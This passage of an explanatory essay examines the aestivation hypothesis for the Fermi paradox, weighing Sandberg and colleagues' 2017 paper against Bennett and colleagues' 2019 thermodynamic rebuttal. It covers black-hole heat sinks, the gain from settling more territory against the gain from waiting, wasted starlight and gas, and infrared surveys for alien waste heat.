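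Hanson concludes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that aliens may well want to run slowly but should start as soon as possible. The second point is weaker, because if matter lasts 10^33 years, sleeping through the first trillion loses only a tiny fraction of the time available. But running slowly matters for the Fermi paradox, because a civilization that is awake but uses its negentropy very gradually might be almost as hard to see as one that is asleep.

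### Black holes

Large black holes are already colder than the sky. In December 1997 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed cooling computers by pointing a radiator at a black hole and insulating the radiator's other side (Dai 1997, *the ultimate refrigerator*). A hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 K by the standard formula (Dai's version gave 10^-8 K), so in principle erasing a bit would take tens of millions of times less energy than at 3 K. Sandberg (1997) replied that he liked the idea a lot, and that the hole's finite area would limit how fast it could take in entropy, though he thought the rate was probably still very large.

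Hanson (1997) thought the analysis was confused. He argued, as he would again in 2014, that an erasure uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature. He added that if cold erasures truly used less, someone could erase bits in the cold, reverse the operation in the heat, and have a perpetual motion machine. Dai pointed out that this cycle is just a heat engine, which stops when the temperature difference runs out. Hanson (1998) agreed, but said a civilization could do anything it could do by erasing bits in the cold by erasing them in the heat and running a heat engine between the hot and cold places. Dai accepted that.

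The explanation they settled on also best reconciles the two papers: a cold sink is valuable because the temperature difference between it and a warm store of energy is itself negentropy. As the sky cools, that difference grows, so a civilization with stored energy gains negentropy. But it can already use the negentropy it has, and if a black hole is within reach, it has a great deal.

The entropy of a black hole grows as the square of its mass, whereas the entropy of ordinary matter grows only in proportion to mass. Hanson therefore called black holes by far the largest source of negentropy. If the 2 × 10^45 kg of ordinary matter in the 2017 paper's supercluster all ended up in one black hole, the hole could hold about 10^107 bits. That is far more than the 10^93 erasures of the paper's schedule at 10^-8 K, though well below the 10^115 it gives for the coldest schedule. (The figure for the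 hole comes from the textbook entropy formula and is an upper limit; nobody has shown how to reach it.)

A black hole absorbs heat slowly from a cold shell. Dai calculated that a shell at 1 K around a solar-mass hole would pass only 6.2 watts into it, enough for 6.5 × 10^23 erasures per second. Making the shell ten times colder cuts the energy needed per erasure to a tenth, but it also cuts the rate a thousandfold. By the same formula, if a hole of a billion solar masses had to absorb the 5.7 × 10^21 watts of the supercluster's fastest schedule, the shell around it would settle at about 5.5 K, warmer than the sky. A civilization using only 5 × 10^12 watts, roughly a quarter of what humanity uses, could keep its shell around the same hole at 0.03 K and get a hundred times as many erasures per joule as at 3 K.

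In the 2014 exchange, Hanson said that the time needed to build huge black holes and draw on them probably sets the strongest limit on when a civilization uses its negentropy. A civilization might therefore do most of its computing very late even if the sky's temperature didn't matter. The 2019 paper doesn't discuss black holes, and its "heat death" is an equilibrium with gravity left out. Including black holes would make the paper's second condition even harder to meet, since matter at a uniform temperature could still absorb far more entropy by collapsing.

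### What the model leaves out

Bennett and colleagues treat the background radiation only as a bath with a falling temperature. The real background also thins out as space expands, so a cooling object exchanges heat with it more and more slowly. A finite region may contain too few kinds of light wave for the radiation to act as an infinite bath, which they say could undermine both the original argument and their reply. Classical thermodynamics also ignores the finite size of atoms. Even a photon mass far below the experimental upper limit would matter, because that limit is more than 10^15 times the thermal energy at the de Sitter temperature. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether waiting would still be worthwhile in a realistic cosmology, even for a civilization that met both conditions.

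These gaps affect the 10^30-fold gain more than the one-for-one rule. The gain depends entirely on how the bath behaves at temperatures that no experiment has approached. The rule doesn't involve the bath and requires only a reservoir that is out of equilibrium.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not appear to have published a reply. The page for *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview with Sandberg about aestivation, was updated in April 2019 to note that a new paper had "strongly disputed" the hypothesis. When someone asked on the forum LessWrong which side was right (*in physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*), one reader answered that they wouldn't argue with Charles Bennett about thermodynamics. Another doubted that a civilization would want to maximize computation in the long run, because it might need its answers early to influence the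 fate of the universe. A third replied that a single star system probably has enough computing power for that.

Sandberg still describes erasure much as he did in 2014. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future (with Anders Sandberg)* (2024), he says that swapping an unwanted bit for a known zero need not use energy, but that memory eventually fills up and the lost bit then escapes into the universe as heat. He expects error correction to use the most energy in the long run. Asked for the best solution to the Fermi paradox, he said, without naming aestivation, that the universe is probably very sparsely inhabited because most life never gets beyond single cells.

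## What follows for when and how fully resources are used

A civilization that plans for the far future has to decide when to take control of matter, how to keep it from going to waste, and when to use it. The 2017 paper and the 2019 rebuttal disagree mainly about when to use it. Both favour taking control early, because space is expanding and a civilization that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. Rivals are another reason to start early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a first mover could begin settling space before others could intercept it, since nothing travels faster than light. The first mover's fastest ships would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

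### Reach compared with waiting

Sandberg and colleagues estimated how much mass a civilization could control if it stayed in one supercluster or sent out ships at each of three speeds. The totals below include planets, black holes and the gas inside galaxies, and the last column gives each total as a multiple of the supercluster's.

| Territory | Radius (billion light-years) | Stars (kg) | Intergalactic gas (kg) | Dark matter (kg) | Total (kg) | Multiple |
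|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supercluster | 0.33 | 2.7 × 10^45 | 4.7 × 10^46 | 2.8 × 10^47 | 3.3 × 10^47 | 1 |
| Ships at 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 5.2 × 10^48 | 8.9 × 10^49 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 6.3 × 10^50 | 1,900 |
| Ships at 80% | 7.6 | 3.5 × 10^49 | 5.9 × 10^50 | 3.6 × 10^51 | 4.2 × 10^51 | 12,700 |
| Ships at 99% | 13.3 | 1.9 × 10^50 | 3.2 × 10^51 | 1.9 × 10^52 | 2.3 × 10^52 | 69,000 |

With the fastest ships, a civilization could reach about 7 × 10^4 times the mass of one supercluster, while waiting is supposed to allow up to 10^30 times as much computation from the same mass. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilization would do far better by holding one supercluster and using its resources late than by colonizing everything it can reach and using those resources early.

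A civilization could also settle distant galaxies now and leave their matter unspent, which would multiply the gain from expanding by the gain from waiting. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar point about civilizations devoted to computing, which could keep most of their activity at home and still send probes and archives to nearby stars using few resources. The two gains are also closer in size under realistic assumptions. If protons decay after 10^33 years, waiting multiplies computation by about 400,000, only six times the gain from expanding with the fastest ships. The gain from distant matter is comparatively minor only if waiting yields the full factor of 10^30.

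Under the rebuttal, a civilization has a major reason to acquire more matter, because it can use its negentropy today without penalty and controlling more matter is the most direct way to compute more. Bennett and colleagues add that even inert matter is worth taking, because it can form the walls of their containers for background radiation. Such walls would have no thermodynamic value in a universe that wasn't expanding.

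### What goes to waste in the meantime

The 2017 paper estimates that fusion turns only about 0.07% of a star's mass into radiation over the star's lifetime. It treats this as a minor loss, provided the civilization can later convert the remaining mass into energy. A civilization that could only fuse hydrogen, which releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, would lose a tenth or more of its fuel.

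Starlight also destroys usable order, the quantity that matters in the rebuttal. Light leaves the Sun's surface at about 5,800 K and spreads out into space at a few kelvin. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sandberg compared a civilization's fuel to a wallet of dollar bills, to be spent on cakes that get cheaper after Christmas. Anyone who wants as much cake as possible should keep the bills until the price stops falling. Starlight, however, goes to waste if it isn't used, so a civilization that uses it immediately takes nothing from its reserve. By Landauer's formula, the lifetime output of the stars in the table's supercluster would be enough for about 6 × 10^81 erasures at 3 K, a few billionths of what the civilization could do later with its whole stock.

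Storing the light instead would be difficult. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, notes that chemical stores hold only about one electronvolt per atom. Storing a Sun-like star's lifetime output that way would take nearly a million times as many atoms as the Sun contains. A black hole could absorb the light for later use, but the collectors would visibly dim the star. They would probably still be worth building, because the star radiates the energy equivalent of about 230 Earth masses over its life, and the collectors might need less than one Earth mass. Sandberg and colleagues say that observations already rule out large-scale collection of starlight. A civilization that is saving matter therefore has to be indifferent to a loss that it could apparently prevent using less matter than it would save.

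This objection came up as soon as the paper appeared. The writer of a LessWrong post introducing the paper by Sandberg and colleagues accepted its physics but thought its conclusions "likely wrong", because a sleeping civilization would still want to collect dust and round up stars that might escape their galaxies. One of the paper's co-authors conceded the problem in a follow-up post, *Hidden universal expansion*.

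Other losses are smaller or harder to prevent. Stars of more than about 25 solar masses end as black holes, which lock up about 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars. A civilization could still extract energy from the black holes but could not build anything with that matter. It could prevent this loss by scattering dust through star-forming clouds, so that they cool quickly and break up into smaller stars. A galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year would need a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust, and its stars produce more than a hundred times that much. If the rebuttal is right, though, a civilization might prefer to let the black holes form, since they can absorb so much entropy.

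Bursts of star formation also blow gas out of galaxies. In large galaxies, dark matter holds most of it back, and less than 4% may escape. The 2017 paper considers wrapping the Milky Way in a graphene balloon to catch this gas, but dismisses the idea because the balloon would weigh 1.8 million solar masses and save only about ten times its own weight in gas.

Galaxy collisions throw out gas, stars and dark matter. Avoiding one would require changing a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres per second, which a civilization could do by expelling some of the galaxy's mass. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3.5% of the mass, even if the exhaust leaves at the speed of light, and conclude that a civilization limited to ordinary matter would use up practically all of it. But their rocket equation gives about 0.1% of the total mass, or a few percent of the ordinary matter,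 so avoiding collisions is more attractive than they suggest. The effort would still be conspicuous, because an engine that made the change in a billion years would shine as brightly as more than ten trillion Suns.

Bennett and colleagues suggest, not entirely seriously, that a civilization able to make dark matter could store most of its mass in that form without any visible engineering. Dark matter produces hardly any entropy, and the civilization could convert it back when needed.

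### Hauling matter home

The expansion of space causes the largest loss. After roughly 100 billion years, galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will have separated for good. Even the supercluster in the table would break up. The paper's test for whether gravity can hold a structure together requires about 6 × 10^48 kg in a sphere of that size, 18 times what the table lists. (The comparison is not in the paper.)

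How important this is depends on the civilization's goals. If it values the happiness of separate local communities, each community can use its matter wherever it is. If it values knowledge that everyone shares, matter too far away for communication is worth little, so the civilization has a reason to bring distant matter home.

To do that, it would turn part of the matter into exhaust and use the thrust to drive the rest inward against the expansion. More distant matter has to move faster, so less of it arrives. With perfect engines, the fraction arriving from a distance r is

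e^(−artanh(H0 r/c)),

where H0 is the present expansion rate and c is the speed of light. Adding up everything within reach, Sandberg and colleagues find that a civilization could collect 12,427 times the mass of a supercluster 50 megaparsecs in radius, or 35% of all the reachable matter. This assumes that it already has engines in place everywhere. If they first have to travel out at the speed of light while space expands, the figure falls to 2,705 times the supercluster's mass, and only 7.7% of the matter gets home.

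Both figures hold only if dark matter and thin gas can serve as fuel. If they can't, the yield drops by another factor of a hundred. The calculations also leave out the energy needed to stop at the destination.

Hooper's *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) describes a more modest scheme that moves only stars. The civilization surrounds each star with collectors and uses the star's light to push it inward. The method works best for stars of 0.2 to 1 solar mass and could increase the energy available to the civilization several thousandfold. This increase is similar to the 2017 result, but Hooper's stars come from within several tens of megaparsecs, roughly the region that the 2017 paper treats as a single supercluster.

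Either kind of hauling would be easy to see, and none has been seen. Sandberg and colleagues infer that no civilization in the surveyed universe is trying to gather as much connected matter as possible.

### Patience and limited goals

A civilization that cares much less about the far future than about the present won't wait a trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to be patient, because they will have removed most threats to their survival and because impatient ones would never attempt projects on this scale. They also argue that a delay matters only to the extent that someone experiences it. A civilization that can pause itself would seem to itself to wake immediately, able to do vastly more computation.

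Pausing removes the impatience but leaves the risk, because accidents and attacks can happen while everyone is asleep. As the sky cools, the value of a saved joule grows by about one part in 14 billion each year. If the yearly chance of losing the stored fuel is higher than that, the expected gain from waiting disappears, however cold the universe eventually becomes. For waiting to be worthwhile, the fuel needs a better than even chance of surviving every 10 billion years. (This calculation is not in the 2017 paper.) Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilization could protect its machines and data indefinitely by slowly adding backup copies, but this would not protect its fuel, which cannot be copied.

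Some goals need very little matter. The paper suggests that "stay at home" civilizations, content with what their own neighbourhood will eventually provide, might be common. Even if they are, that doesn't solve the Fermi paradox, because they wouldn't stop a more ambitious neighbour from spreading. A civilization with modest enough goals could also achieve those goals today, so it would have no need to wait.

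A civilization that always wants more computation would wait, but it would also collect starlight and haul in matter. To explain why we see no such activity, the hypothesis needs a civilization that cares about the gain from waiting but not about having thousands of times more matter. That is at least conceivable if waiting multiplies the available computation by 10^30, but it is unconvincing if the factor is 400,000, which is too close to the gain from extra matter. One LessWrong commenter suggested a civilization for which extra computation soon adds very little value. It would care most about making certain that it survives, and could leave a billion star systems to younger species while losing very little.

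A civilization may also need to compute early to stay safe. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin told Gizmodo that sleepers might be attacked by something they had failed to notice. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson expects sleepers to need "substantial activity" to watch for attacks and respond. Garrett notes that a sleeping civilization still needs working machines for monitoring and maintenance. This is compatible with aestivation as long as a small waking part of the civilization can do the work.

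### Guards and the lone exception

Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, stress that one expanding civilization is enough to raise the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues agree that civilizations can't be expected to all behave alike voluntarily, so they rely on the sleeping civilizations' guards, which would also stop the sleepers' own members from using resources early.

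Another LessWrong commenter saw a contradiction in this, asking why sleepers who lose so little by letting stars burn would stop someone else from enclosing those stars and using the light. The best reply is that guards protect the mass rather than the light, and a civilization spreading without limit would eventually threaten that mass. But such guards could tolerate a newcomer that used the light of a few stars, so they may explain why nobody has taken over the Galaxy but not why astronomers have found no smaller projects.

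The guards would also have to be able to defeat an attack. Defenders have far more equipment on hand than attackers can ship across interstellar space, but as a call for reinforcements spreads outward, the forces that can converge on one place grow with the square of the time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that defence seems to have the advantage on the largest scales, because the expansion of space pulls opponents apart. On smaller scales, he thought safety depended on moving unpredictably, and that anyone who stayed in one place was fairly vulnerable. A stock of matter that has to last a trillion years may be vulnerable for this reason. Its owners could threaten to destroy it rather than surrender it, which would remove the motive for an invader who only wanted resources.

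*Hidden universal expansion* offers a different reason for silence. A spreading civilization might hide until it had surrounded younger ones, so that they couldn't see it coming and flee. Hiding works only in the region that its light has reached but its ships have not. If the ships travel at 99% of the speed of light, that region is just 3% of the volume its light has reached.

### What surveys have found

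Most surveys look for active civilizations. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors around a star, would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared heat. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for this heat in 129 nearby galaxies by modelling the light from their stars, dust and central black holes. They could explain every galaxy's light without Dyson spheres. In a typical galaxy that has stopped forming stars and has no bright central black hole, collectors warmer than about 100 K could be capturing at most 0.3% of the starlight. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors that capture a quarter of the starlight.

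Larger surveys have also found nothing, though they are less precise. A 2015 search of about 100,000 objects could rule out only civilizations that used more than 50 to 80% of their galaxy's light. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) set much lower limits for about 20,000 galaxies. But, as Curtis and colleagues point out, it left out galaxies whose dust or central black holes glow brightly in the infrared, where artificial heat would be hardest to recognize. The astronomer Brian Lacki searched for galaxies completely enclosed in cold shells and found none among about three million.

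These results are evidence against civilizations that use resources early on a galactic scale. They are unsurprising if the 2017 hypothesis is right, because nearly all civilizations would be dormant. If the rebuttal is right, civilizations have no thermodynamic reason to be idle, so the absence of waste heat is better evidence that large civilizations are rare.

The surveys could still have missed colder or smaller activity. Garrett suggests looking for computers far from their stars, at about 5 to 28 K, where each joule can erase more bits. For nearby stars, existing far-infrared and submillimetre data could in principle reveal about 10^20 watts of their waste heat. That is less than a millionth of the Sun's output, but a civilization that was almost entirely asleep could easily use less around any one star.

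The 2017 paper's predictions concern matter rather than heat. Aestivating civilizations might leave galaxies with too few heavy stars or too little escaping gas, or clusters more massive than standard cosmology predicts. The heat surveys didn't test for these signs, but plenty of matter is going to waste in known galaxies. Curtis and colleagues' sample includes ultraluminous infrared galaxies, in which bursts of star formation can drive out up to ten billion solar masses of gas. The Andromeda galaxy is also approaching ours and may collide with it in several billion years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any aestivators near us either care only about their own galaxy or supercluster, or have spread widely and don't care whether their settlements stay in contact.

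Sandberg also suggested to Gizmodo that one could test the hypothesis directly by launching self-replicating probes toward the whole reachable universe and seeing whether robot guardians arrive to stop them. He added that this might be very risky.
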